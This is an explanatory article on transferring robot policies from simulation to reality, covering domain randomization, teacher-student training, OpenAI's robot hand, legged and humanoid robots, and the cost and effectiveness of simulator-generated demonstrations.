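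In simulation, a robot hand's fingers can pass into the object they hold. Abuelsamen cites a study in which a simulated grasp with fingers deep inside an object could score better than a proper one, because the object got caught in the hand and couldn't fall. Few papers on robot hands report how far the fingers go inside the object.

Overlap between simulated parts can also spoil training. In Tang, Lin and colleagues' *IndustReal* (2023), a simulated arm learned to push pegs into holes with half a millimeter of clearance. The simulator let pegs and holes overlap, and success stayed below 40% even when the researchers counted insertions that relied on overlap. They then ignored every training episode with more than 1 millimeter of overlap and reduced the reward for smaller overlaps. Success rose to between 85% and 88%, and most of the insertions involved very little overlap.

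### A test of the causes with 10,000 real trials

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (March 2026) tested which differences between simulation and reality matter most for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. They trained one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, to imitate 100 demonstrations of each task in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, then ran it on a real robot without any real training data.

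The five tasks were clicking a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles. In more than 10,000 real trials, the researchers moved the objects and changed the tablecloth, the lighting, the objects themselves or the clutter on the table. They also trained versions of the policy on simulated data that varied in different ways. The table gives the average success rate across the five tasks. Each real-world figure comes from 1,560 trials.

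| What varied in the training data | Simulated tests in unfamiliar conditions | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Clutter on the table | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background textures | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| All five | 53% | 38% |
| All five, with crude rendering | – | 15% |
| All five, with distorted physics | – | 30% |

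Varying table height and camera position helped most, although the table moved by at most 3 centimeters and the camera by at most 1. Jin and colleagues suggest that this variation strengthens the connection between the policy's visual input and how it moves the arm. Changing the camera position at every step instead of once per episode added about six percentage points, as did changing the background at every step.

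For the distorted physics, Jin and colleagues cut friction from 0.5 to 0.001 and gravity to 0.05 meters per second squared, far weaker than on the Moon. Real-world success fell only from 38% to 30%, whereas crude rendering cut it to 15%. They conclude that realistic images matter more than realistic physics. Physics probably mattered less in part because the policy copied arm movements from successful demonstrations instead of discovering them by trial and error, so it had no chance to exploit the distortions. The drop also varied by task. Success at stacking bowls fell only from 63% to 59%, but success with the bottles halved and success with the hammer fell from 12% to 3%.

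They also report that raising rendering quality above medium helps little. Their averages don't quite support this, since the real-world success rate was 30% with medium rendering and 38% with the best, a difference as large as the effect of the distorted physics.

Jin and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning in the simulator, using a version of the model with a different output format. After imitation alone, this version succeeded in 6% of real trials. Reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised the success rate to 33%, and adding variation to the simulator raised it to 43%.

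The longest task transferred best, although the simulation lemma might suggest that it would transfer worst. Bowl stacking took 313 steps on average, and the policy trained on all five kinds of variation succeeded in 65% of simulated tests and 63% of real ones. The simulated figure may be slightly low, since Zhou and colleagues found ejected objects in the same RoboTwin task. The hammer task took only 113 steps, yet success dropped from 49% in simulation to 12% on the real robot. With clutter on the real table, no policy trained only by imitation hit the block.

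## Reinforcement learning in simulators and the methods that make it transfer

Developers usually train policies by trial and error in an imperfect simulator, which they vary during training so that the range of variation includes the real robot. They often also train the policy to adapt to the conditions it encounters. These methods work best for legged robots.

### Training a robot to walk

Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained a policy to make a four-legged Unitree Go2 follow joystick commands. They simulated 8,192 copies of the robot on flat, empty ground. At each control step, the policy receives 45 numbers per robot, including joint angles, body tilt and commanded speed, but no camera images. It outputs a target angle for each of the 12 joints, which a simple controller converts into motor torques.

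The reward rises when the robot moves at the commanded speed and falls when it slips, falls over or uses large torques. After a short stretch of walking, the PPO algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the prediction of a second network, the critic. It makes actions that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far the policy can change in one update. The 8,192 copies then continue with the new policy, each restarting when it falls or reaches 1,000 steps.

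The run used 250 million steps and took about 11 minutes on an RTX 4070 Ti, a consumer graphics card, including three minutes to compile the program. Each copy ran for about 30,000 steps. If the policy acts 50 times a second, that is ten minutes of walking per copy and 58 days in total.

The researchers then tested the policy on the real robot, on carpet and on a wet vinyl sheet that stood in for ice. On the wet sheet, a policy trained with a fixed friction coefficient of 1.0 fell in 3 of 10 trials, while one trained with coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0 fell in none of 10. That difference could be due to chance. The results were clearer on the side of a slope in a hall that imitates the Moon's surface. There, a policy trained without any variation fell in 9 of 10 trials, and the one with varied friction fell in some. A third policy, trained on slopes that rose in stages to 20 degrees, didn't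 fall, though it sometimes stopped halfway across and stayed there.

Developers then correct the simulator and retrain, which they can do several times a day when a run takes 11 to 15 minutes.

### Domain randomization

Varying friction and slope in this way is domain randomization. As an algorithm, it has five steps:

1. Choose a range for every uncertain property of the simulator, such as friction, mass or motor delay.
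2. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every property and keep it until the episode ends.
3. Run the policy without giving it the values.
4. Update the policy to raise its average reward across all the copies.
5. Return to step 2 until the average stops rising.

If $e$ is the list of drawn values, $p(e)$ the distribution they come from and $J(\pi_\theta; e)$ the total reward of a policy with weights $\theta$ in that version of the simulator, the training solves

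$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p(e)}\left[ J(\pi_\theta; e) \right]$$

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI varied the simulated physics widely when they trained a robot hand to turn a block. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), masses ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times their starting values, friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times, and joint damping from 0.3 to 3 times.

Randomization handles inaccurate parameter values better than missing physics. Liu's Stanford course notes, *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, list effects that many simulators leave out, such as bending robot parts, the interaction of tires with soil, and complex airflow. Varying the friction coefficient doesn't make a rigid simulated leg bend, so developers add crude substitutes for the missing effects. Andrychowicz and colleagues delayed the robot hand's commands, added play to its motors, and pushed the block with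 small random forces.

One cost of randomization is slower learning. Without it, the simulated hand learned to turn the block after about 3 years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours of computing. With all the randomization, reaching the same skill took about 100 years of experience and 50 hours. (Abuelsamen's figure of 30 hours on the same machines presumably refers to an earlier point in training.)

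Randomizing the simulator can also make a robot too cautious. If it can't tell ice from carpet, it has to walk on carpet as if it might be ice. Naik and colleagues suspect that their robot stopped on the slope because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. Liu warns that ranges that are too wide can make the task impossible, if no single way of moving works in every version of the simulator. And because training maximizes average reward across versions, a policy can do well overall while failing in a rare version, which may be the one closest to reality.

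Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of ranges. Their automatic domain randomization starts from a single simulator, set to values measured on the real hand. From time to time, the program fixes one property at the edge of its current range, draws the others as usual and counts the policy's successes. When it has enough counts, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the edge moves outward by a fixed amount, and if it is below a lower threshold, the edge moves back. They measure the overall width of the ranges by

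$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of randomized properties and $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the lower and upper edges for property $i$.

The policy starts with an easy problem that becomes harder as its skill grows. To check whether this order mattered, Akkaya and colleagues also trained policies from scratch with ranges of four fixed widths. Policies trained with the automatic method learned much faster than any of these, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower the learning.

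### Teachers and students

Under randomization, the policy does not observe the drawn values, although the simulator has them. Teacher-student methods use these values during training but do not need them on the robot.

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used the method on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They wanted it to cross rough ground without cameras, using only its joint sensors and a motion sensor in the body. Training such a policy directly failed, because it received too little useful feedback to learn to walk in a reasonable time. So they first trained a teacher that received the exact shape of the ground and the contacts at the feet. The teacher learned quickly. They then trained a student to imitate it from a record of the robot's own recent sensor readings:

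$$\text{teacher: } a_t \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t, e), \qquad \text{student: } a_t \sim \pi_S(\cdot \mid o_{t-k}, \dots, o_t)$$

The student can imitate the teacher because the record contains evidence of the hidden conditions. When a foot slips, for example, the leg travels farther than it would on firm ground. The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes the student as building an internal representation of its surroundings by imitating the teacher.

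Lee and colleagues trained a walking policy in simulation using only rigid ground, with hills and steps. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water. It still climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimeters while carrying a 10-kilogram load, which was 22.7% of its total weight and had never appeared in training. An older controller, which engineers had built from models of the robot, could not climb any step with the load. The policy also lifted the robot's foot higher after it caught on an edge, a reflex nobody had programmed. In a competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the policy drove two robots through four 60-minute underground missions without failing. These missions are stronger evidence than a few short laboratory trials because nobody was allowed to touch the robots during them.

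The method adds a training stage, and as *SleepWalking* (2026) points out, it can limit the student to information and behaviors that the teacher has. For example, a teacher with a perfect map of the ground has no reason to test a doubtful foothold, so its student may never learn to. A common alternative gives the hidden information only to the critic, which is used in training but not on the robot, so the policy can learn from its own sensors in a single stage. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their robot hand this way.

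### Inferring friction and load from recent motion

Randomization makes policies cautious, but a policy that estimates its current conditions can avoid some of that caution. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses two networks. The base policy takes the robot's sensor readings and a short list of numbers that summarizes properties such as friction and load. During training, this summary is computed from the simulator's true values for those properties. A second network, the adaptation module, then learns to estimate the summary from the robot's recent motion, and the real robot uses this estimate. Without any real-world training, a small four-legged robot crossed sand, pebbles, tall grass and stairs.

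A policy with memory can learn to adapt without a separate module. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared networks with and without memory on the block task. In a simulator without randomization, the two did equally well. On the real hand, after training with randomization, the network with memory achieved a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with 3.5 for the one without. After the network had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its memory could also be used to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average, with 80% accuracy.

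Akkaya and colleagues looked for the same effect in 10,000 simulated trials with a Rubik's cube. The hand's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. When they erased the memory partway through, the next flips became slower and then sped up again. When they disabled a finger joint, the hand failed more often at first and then less often, though it never did quite as well as a hand whose joint had been disabled from the start.

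### OpenAI's robot hand

These experiments were part of a project that ran for more than two years. In May 2017, OpenAI began training a humanlike hand to solve a Rubik's cube, and succeeded in simulation that July. A year later, according to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the real hand could still only turn a block.

In the block task, the hand had to rotate a block to a given orientation, then to another, until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 rotations. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies with different parts of the randomization left out and gave each one 10 trials on the real hand.

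| What the training simulator varied | Median rotations in a row, real hand |
|---|---|
| Everything | 13 |
| Everything except sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Everything except physical properties | 2 |
| Everything except added effects such as delays and random forces | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 |

With everything varied, the policy reached a median of 50 rotations in simulation, the maximum. Its 10 real trials averaged 18.8 and ranged from 1 to 50, so a large reality gap remained. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy about a year later, its average fell to 4.0, presumably because they had modified the hand. Randomization had made the policy more tolerant of errors in the simulator, but only to a limited extent.

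For the Rubik's cube, OpenAI trained the policy for several months on 64 GPUs and about 29,000 CPU cores, which produced roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. A standard solving program worked out the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out. In each test, the hand started with a solved cube and applied one fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving a scrambled cube. The full scramble needed 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube, and the halfway point came after about 15 quarter turns. Each policy had 10 trials. In the first four rows, the cube contained sensors that reported the angles of its faces.

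| Policy | Average turns and flips completed | Reached halfway | Completed the scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, 2 weeks of training | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, 2 weeks | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The same policy, with cameras tracking the faces | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

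OpenAI announced that the hand solved the cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles. Both percentages come from the same 10 attempts at a single scramble, the 6 and 2 trials in the fourth row, with a cube that reported its own state. OpenAI's video does show the hand solving a whole cube, and according to the BBC's *Robot hand solves Rubik's cube, but not the grand challenge*, a solve took about four minutes on average.

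The results still support wider randomization. By Akkaya and colleagues' measure, the widest ranges were on average almost three times as wide as the hand-set ones, and every increase in width coincided with better results on the real hand. But the policies with the widest ranges also had the most training, so the effect of width alone is uncertain. The two-week policies are a fairer comparison because both used the same computing power, but neither made much progress on the task.

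OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020. The public learned of it in July 2021, when cofounder Wojciech Zaremba discussed the decision on a podcast. He said that the company made enormous progress wherever it had data and that a lack of data had held robotics back, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. The team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning on data it generated itself. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reports that Zaremba still believed in the approach but thought some components were missing.

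OpenAI formed a new robotics team in 2024 and merged it into its main research and product groups in November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) reports that the company now thinks general models such as GPT-6 Astra can control robots directly. In an NVIDIA study, an agent built on Astra succeeded in 74.8% of object-handling tasks on a simulated benchmark, against 51% for the best specialized robot model. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, cautions that such models are slow and run on remote servers, so robots still need small policies on board. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* says that OpenAI is still developing a humanoid and reportedly hopes to show it in 2027.

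### From days to minutes

While OpenAI spent months on the hand, training for legged robots became much shorter. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) report that earlier policies for four-legged robots on difficult ground took 12 hours to train if they walked blind and 82 to 120 hours if they also sensed the terrain. Using one workstation GPU, they trained ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under 4 minutes and over slopes, stairs and obstacles in 20 minutes. The 20-minute run was up to 360 times faster than the earlier training, though the earlier policies learned on different terrain and hardware.

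Running the physics on the GPU was only part of the change, because PPO also needed new settings. The amount of experience behind each policy update is

$$B = n_{\text{robots}} \times n_{\text{steps}}$$

where $n_{\text{steps}}$ is the number of steps each robot takes between updates. With thousands of robots, $n_{\text{steps}}$ has to be small, or each update has to process far more data than it can use. Below about 25 steps, or half a second of walking, the policy learned poorly, because the consequences of an action hadn't had time to appear. This sets a limit on how much extra copies can help.

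Rudin and colleagues also arranged the terrain in levels, as in a game, with step heights rising from 5 to 20 centimeters. A robot that walked off the edge of its 8-meter square moved up a level, and one that covered less than half the expected distance moved down. With about 4,000 robots spread over the levels, the difficulty adjusted automatically to the policy's skill. The training also included random pushes, varied friction, and a neural network that modeled ANYmal's unusual motors, and the resulting policies worked on the real robot.

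Humanoids are harder to balance than four-legged robots, but Seo and colleagues' 15-minute training runs in 2025 brought them into the same range.

### Humanoids and hands in 2026

Many humanoid robot projects now stack two policies. The lower policy, which developers train by reinforcement learning in a simulator, turns a desired movement into joint commands and keeps the robot upright. The upper policy determines where the robot goes and what its hands do, and it often learns from recordings of people or robots.

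*VioLA* (2026) trains its upper policy on human data and places it over a fixed body controller. The robot follows written instructions without extra training for each task. *$\zeta_0$* (2026) sends 64 motion commands to SONIC, a body controller that several projects share, and 12 to the hands, and learns each task from demonstrations. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes the upper policy as program code. *HuGo* tests the programs in simulation and then runs the three best for each task on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, also with SONIC as the body controller.

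| Policy | Task | Successes in real trials |
|---|---|---|
| *VioLA* | Standing, raising an arm, bending, walking, sitting down, getting up | 30 of 30 |
| *VioLA* | Handling objects | 31 of 35 |
| *$\zeta_0$*, better version | Three household tasks with several stages | 23 of 30 |
| *HuGo*, best program | First task | 14 of 15 |
| *HuGo*, best program | Second task | 10 of 15 |

The numbers of trials are small, and even 30 successes out of 30 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. *HuGo* also relied on a motion capture system for its observations, which a robot in a home would not have, and some of its other programs did worse on the real robot than in simulation. Still, the pattern matches the design of these systems. Body movements, which the lower policy learned in simulation, hardly ever fail, while tasks with objects or several stages fail more often. In *$\zeta_0$*,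 all five policies compared succeeded in 80% to 93% of trials on the three single-stage tasks, but the weakest fell to 37% on the multi-stage tasks.

Simulation also makes it easier to move a skill to a new robot. *Workhorse* (2026) used the same human recordings to retrain its policies for a larger humanoid. In simulation, the new robot successfully carried a box in 83 of 100 episodes, compared with 77 for the original. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trains entirely on simulated demonstrations and reports that real-world success in five harder settings rose from 23% to 69%.

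Results for robot hands are weaker. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) describes policies that turn a cube in a LEAP hand, a research robot hand. Although the researchers fitted the simulator to the real hardware and used domain randomization, the best policy averaged only 2.0 successful rotations in a row over 10 trials. OpenAI's best policy in 2019 averaged 32.0 on the block task. The hands and the amounts of training differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that OpenAI's result took an unusual amount of effort.

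Simpler skills transfer more easily. In *DexLink* (2026), policies trained only in simulation grasped and lifted four real objects, two of which were not used in training. The paper ran 10 trials per object and calls the evidence preliminary. *DAPPT* (2026) tests six tool-use skills in 20 real trials each. It reports that the hand usually made the right motion, and it scores task success separately, since a hand can swing a tool correctly and still miss.

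### Why walking transfers better than handling

Walking, running and flying depend mostly on the robot's own body, which its maker can measure. A drone's motion in open air, for example, follows from its weight, rotor thrust and drag. A robot hand's task also depends on the object it handles, and each new object has a different shape, weight and surface. Andrychowicz and colleagues designed their randomization for a block. When they retrained the policy on an eight-sided prism, it achieved a median of 5 rotations on the real hand. With a ball, it achieved only a few, perhaps because they hadn't varied how objects roll.

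Sensing is also easier for walking than for handling objects. Lee and colleagues' robot walked through snow and bushes using only sensors inside its body, which the surroundings could not block. A robot hand's fingers, however, cover the object it holds. OpenAI tracked the fingertips with a motion capture system, and replacing the sensors in the Rubik's cube with cameras reduced the number of trials that reached the halfway point from 6 to 2.

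Handling objects is less forgiving than walking. A walking robot can place its foot in many spots without falling and correct a bad step with the next one, but a hand that drops an object has failed. *Closing the Reality Gap* notes that turning an object repeatedly is much harder than turning it once, because the hand has to regain a stable grip after each turn. The paper's own task involves rotation about only one axis. Rewards for handling objects are also harder to write. A reward for moving at the commanded speed covers most of what a walking policy has to do, whereas Liu lists dexterous handling and long tasks among those for which a good reward is hard to specify.

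Lee and colleagues concluded from their robot's success on mud and snow that simulating the full variety of the physical world may be unnecessary. This seems right for walking, where mud is a disturbance, and a policy that has learned to recover from stumbling on rigid steps can often recover from sinking as well. But a robot that folds a shirt has to use the way the fabric bends, and it can't practice that in a simulator that models only rigid objects.

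## Generated demonstrations for robot hands and arms

Imitation learning is attractive for teaching robots to handle objects because it needs no reward and gives a policy little chance to exploit a simulator's mistakes. Its main drawback is the time operators spend giving demonstrations, but developers can avoid most of this by having a program perform the task in a simulator.

### Three ways to generate a demonstration

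MimicGen, a system from 2023, starts with a few demonstrations that a person records. Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, use the same technique and describe its steps. The program cuts each recording into segments and ties each segment to an object, so that picking up the cup belongs to the cup and setting it down belongs to the shelf. In a new layout, the gripper follows the same path relative to the object:

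$$T'_t = T'_{\text{obj}}\,T_{\text{obj}}^{-1}\,T_t$$

Here $T_t$ is the gripper's recorded position and orientation at step $t$, $T_{\text{obj}}$ is the object's position and orientation in the recording, and the primes mark the new layout. If the cup now stands 20 centimeters to the left, the whole path shifts by the same amount. The program joins the segments with simple movements, runs the result in the simulator and keeps it if the task succeeds.

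Later versions extended the technique to long tasks (SkillMimicGen), two robot hands (DexMimicGen) and soft objects (SoftMimicGen). RoboCasa365, the simulated kitchen data in the *SLA* mixture, also multiplies human recordings. The new motions can't differ much from the recorded ones, which limits the technique. *SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) points out that recordings of a cabinet that opens with a straight pull may not help with one whose door swings.

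A motion planner can generate demonstrations without a recording. A developer or a language model specifies a goal, such as "the banana is on the plate". The planner searches for a sequence of actions that would achieve it, then for grasps and arm paths that avoid collisions. RoboTwin 2.0, the simulator in which Jin and colleagues generated their training data, produces demonstrations this way. The planner uses exact positions that the policy never receives, much like the teacher in the teacher-student method for walking robots.

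Someone must first define the actions a planner can use. Baik and Lee wrote a library of skills such as grasping, pouring and opening, and they list this dependence on people as a limitation of their method. Longer tasks are also harder to plan. The planner that Sato and colleagues used succeeded in every attempt to put a block into a bowl, but in only 62% of attempts to put two pieces of fruit on a plate.

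In the third method, a coding agent builds the scene and writes a program for the task. It runs the program in the simulator, reads the errors and corrects the code until the task succeeds. The program still calls a planner to move the arm, so the methods overlap, but the agent replaces the engineer who would otherwise model the objects and write the task by hand. Eric Jang (2021), a roboticist who preferred real data, cited this engineering work as a drawback of simulators. He wrote that in the real world, a researcher could get varied data by grabbing the nearest household object, without writing any code.

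### How DemoFoundry works

*DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) uses a physics engine to produce the motion and a video model to produce the images. A physics engine records exact motor commands, but its images look artificial. A video model makes realistic images, but objects in its videos often move or touch inconsistently. The videos also come without motor commands, so a developer would have to estimate them from the images, which introduces errors.

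The experiment by Jin and colleagues supports this division of work, since crude rendering hurt their policy much more than distorted physics did.

The video model, which Wang and colleagues call the renderer, has to change how a recording looks without changing what happens in it. To train it, they needed pairs of real and simulated videos of the same movement. They took real recordings from four public robot datasets and had an agent running on GPT-6 Astra rebuild each scene from the images. The agent then replayed the robot's recorded commands in a physics engine and filmed the result from the original camera position to produce the proxy, a plain simulated video.

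A program compared the outlines of the objects in the two videos. If any outline overlapped its counterpart by less than 80%, the agent adjusted the object's shape, size or starting position and tried again, up to three times. In a test, about a third of the recordings passed on the first attempt and 40% after three corrections. The researchers discarded those that still failed and kept 1,884 pairs, or about 25 hours of video counting each camera separately. They then trained existing video models to turn each proxy, together with the first real frame, into the real video.

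For a new task, DemoFoundry needs a photograph of the scene, a model of the robot, the camera positions and a written instruction. It then works in six steps:

1. The agent rebuilds the objects in the simulator and writes a program for the task. The program looks up the objects' current positions, so it also works when they move.
2. The simulator places the objects at random and runs the program, recording the joint positions, the commands and a proxy video for each camera.
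3. An automatic check discards the attempt if the task failed.
4. An image model combines the layout of the first proxy frame with the look of the photograph to make a realistic first frame.
5. The renderer converts the proxy to realistic video in clips of about 6.5 seconds, starting each clip from the last frame of the one before.
6. The program pairs the finished video with the commands from step 2.

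The images and commands have to stay synchronized. If the rendered gripper closes on a can later than the simulated one did, the policy learns to lift too early. Wang and colleagues checked when interactions happened in the rendered videos and found that 95% fell within half a second of the simulator's timing, compared with 81% without the training on pairs. Half a second is more than 12 control steps for this robot, so timing errors of several steps could pass the check. They also report that the separate camera views can be inconsistent with each other and that errors can build up from clip to clip.

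### Results on a real robot

Wang and colleagues tested the demonstrations on a two-armed robot that was not in DemoFoundry's development data. The tasks were putting a can on a tray, stacking blocks and putting a pen in a holder. They trained two policies separately for each task. Diffusion Policy learns from scratch, while π0.5 is a large vision-language-action model that the company Physical Intelligence had already trained on other data, including many real robot recordings. Each figure in the table is the average success rate over 90 real trials, 30 for each task.

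| Demonstrations per task | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated, plain images | 12% | 28% |
| 50 simulated, rendered by DemoFoundry | 47% | 60% |
| 50 real | 49% | 62% |
| 50 real and 100 simulated, plain images | 48% | 63% |
| 50 real and 100 rendered by DemoFoundry | 72% | 82% |

The first two rows use the same 50 movements and differ only in the images, so the images account for π0.5's improvement from 28% to 60%. With either policy, the real demonstrations produced two more successes in 90 trials than the rendered ones. That difference could easily be chance, and with so few trials the true gap could be ten points or more in either direction.

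Adding plain simulated demonstrations to the real ones made almost no difference, while adding rendered ones raised success by 20 points or more. Without any real data, the success rate of π0.5 rose from 42% with 25 rendered demonstrations per task to 60% with 50, 78% with 100 and 86% with 200.

The researchers also compared DemoFoundry with ordinary domain randomization of colors, materials and lighting. They could get similar variety from DemoFoundry just by editing the renderer's written instructions. They then tested the can task with a green bottle, a different background and altered lighting. The policy trained with DemoFoundry succeeded in 21, 22 and 18 of 30 trials, respectively, while the policy trained with ordinary randomization succeeded in 5, 10 and 2. Both training sets had included changes of these kinds, so the test conditions were not entirely new to either policy. The study's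 three tasks all involve rigid objects on a table, which are well suited to a physics engine.

### What a demonstration costs

The agent's work on a new task cost about $9 in these runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that rendering then costs $0.765 for each 30-second demonstration with three cameras, assuming 15.3 minutes on an H100, a data-center GPU, at $3 an hour. For comparison, they put teleoperation at $290 per usable hour of data, or $2.42 for 30 seconds. In dollars, the average cost of each of $N$ generated demonstrations is

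$$\bar{C}(N) = \frac{9}{N} + 0.765$$

Generation is cheaper than teleoperation when $N$ exceeds 9 / (2.42 − 0.765), or about 5.4, which means six or more demonstrations. For 100 demonstrations, generation costs an average of about $0.86 each.

An hour of data contains 120 such demonstrations. Rendering them costs about $92, or $101 with the setup for one task, compared with $290 for teleoperation. The rendering takes 30.6 GPU-hours, so a single H100 produces finished demonstrations about 30 times slower than real time. The physics engines described earlier run thousands of times faster than real time, but their speed hardly matters here because nearly all the computing time goes into rendering images.

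Only the $9 figure comes from actual runs. The $0.765 figure is based on an assumed GPU time per clip, and the $290 figure comes from a blog post by the Robotics Center of Silicon Valley. If teleoperation cost half as much, generation would pay off at the 21st demonstration instead of the sixth.

The estimate also leaves out collecting the original real recordings, training the renderer, and having agents rebuild thousands of scenes to make its training pairs, most of which failed the check. This work is done only once, so it matters little to a company generating millions of demonstrations but a lot to a laboratory that wants 200. People still have to calibrate the cameras and test the policy on the robot. The estimate counts every generated demonstration as equal to a real one.

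Sato and colleagues measured how long it takes to generate demonstrations. Their system, DREAM, rebuilds a workspace from a short video and then combines two of the methods above. A planner makes 50 demonstrations, and a program creates more by adapting them to new layouts, as MimicGen does. Only about a third of the adapted attempts pass the checks.

DREAM needs 36 minutes for the block task and 95 for the fruit task, mostly for planning, before it produces its first demonstration. After that, each demonstration takes a few seconds. Its total elapsed time drops below that of teleoperation at 73 demonstrations for the block task and 168 for the fruit task. By these figures, each generated demonstration saves roughly half a minute over teleoperation once the initial work is done.

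### How many generated demonstrations equal a real one

Generated demonstrations can cost less each than real ones and still not save money if the policy needs many more of them. Sato and colleagues trained π0.5 separately on 1,000 generated demonstrations and on 100 teleoperated ones, then tested each version in 15 real trials per task. With generated data, π0.5 succeeded 14 times on the block task and 13 times on the fruit task, compared with 13 and 12 times with teleoperated data. SmolVLA, a smaller model, also had one more success with generated data on the block task, but on the fruit task it succeeded once with generated data and four times with teleoperated data.

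Ten generated demonstrations helped π0.5 about as much as one real demonstration. Sato and colleagues conclude that generated demonstrations are less useful because their movements include unnecessary wrist rotations and detours. DemoFoundry's program computes a new movement for every layout, which may be why its demonstrations came closer to being as useful as real ones.

If DREAM takes 3 seconds for each additional demonstration, its 1,000 block demonstrations would take about 86 minutes, while 100 teleoperated ones would take about 54. Teleoperation is therefore faster if the policy needs all 1,000 to match the 100 teleoperated ones. But an operator has to work throughout those 54 minutes, whereas DREAM requires only a scan, a calibration and an instruction, however many demonstrations it makes.

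Baik and Lee wanted to find out whether simulation could replace real demonstrations. They generated about 200,000 demonstrations, or 2,778 hours, of 35 household tasks for wheeled, two-armed robots. They also used the simulator's exact data on each scene to produce about a million questions and answers, for example on whether a mug is within reach. They used no real demonstrations, but they had to record the real robot's movements to calibrate the simulator, which reduced the average error in the gripper's position from 83 to 13 millimeters.

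A planner's demonstrations show only movements that go as planned, but a robot running a trained policy misses grasps and parks in awkward places. Baik and Lee therefore ran their policy in other simulated homes and trained it further on 460 hours of its own attempts, including retries. The policy succeeded in 14 of 100 real trials in a mock kitchen without this extra data and in 38 with it.

The researchers compared the result with π0.5, which they fine-tuned on 200 real demonstrations per task, all from the mock kitchen.

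| Where the robot worked | π0.5 with 200 real demonstrations per task | SimVLA, simulated demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, as in the real demonstrations | 58 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Mock kitchen, objects and furniture moved | 26 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Mock kitchen, new background and lighting | 37 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| A pantry | 3 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
| A real home | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

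In the familiar kitchen, the policy trained on simulated demonstrations got somewhat further through the tasks than one trained on 50 real demonstrations per task, but not as far as one trained on 200. In other rooms, it got much further than the policy trained on 200. Much of this advantage comes from variety, because the simulated data covered 100 houses and the real data covered one kitchen. A fairer comparison would use 200 real demonstrations spread over many homes, but these would cost much more to collect because somebody would have to take the robot to each home.

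The advantage in new rooms is real, but a robot that fails in more than half of its attempts isn't useful. In June 2026, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues reported a similar result in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*. Their model, which predicts future video frames along with the robot's actions, learned four tasks, including lifting a banana and opening a drawer, from about 800 generated demonstrations each. It succeeded in 14 of 40 real trials (35%), while Diffusion Policy, trained on 50 real demonstrations per task, succeeded in 10 of 40.

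According to the paper, the two models differ too much for a controlled comparison. The simulated approach was also expensive, since training used 40 H100s for about 72 hours, which would cost about $8,600 at $3 per GPU-hour. The 200 real demonstrations for the other policy would cost less than $500 at $2.42 each.

### Mixing simulated, human and real data

Most developers can combine sources of training data. In *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), Fang, Liang and colleagues used simulated data to teach a policy how the robot moves, and recordings of people's hands to teach it what real scenes look like. They collected 500 episodes from each source for each of four two-armed tasks. They trained one network on both, with separate parts for simulated images, real images, robot movements and hand movements. They then removed the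 parts for simulated images and hand movements and trained the rest on 80 real robot episodes per task.

In scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and objects, the policy succeeded in 62.5% of 80 trials. The same network succeeded in 8.8% when trained only on the real episodes, and adding either human recordings or simulation alone raised this to at most 27.5%. On a bowl-stacking task, success fell from 80% to 20% when the researchers removed the variety of backgrounds from the human recordings. Simulation helped most when the bowls stood outside the area that the human and real recordings covered.

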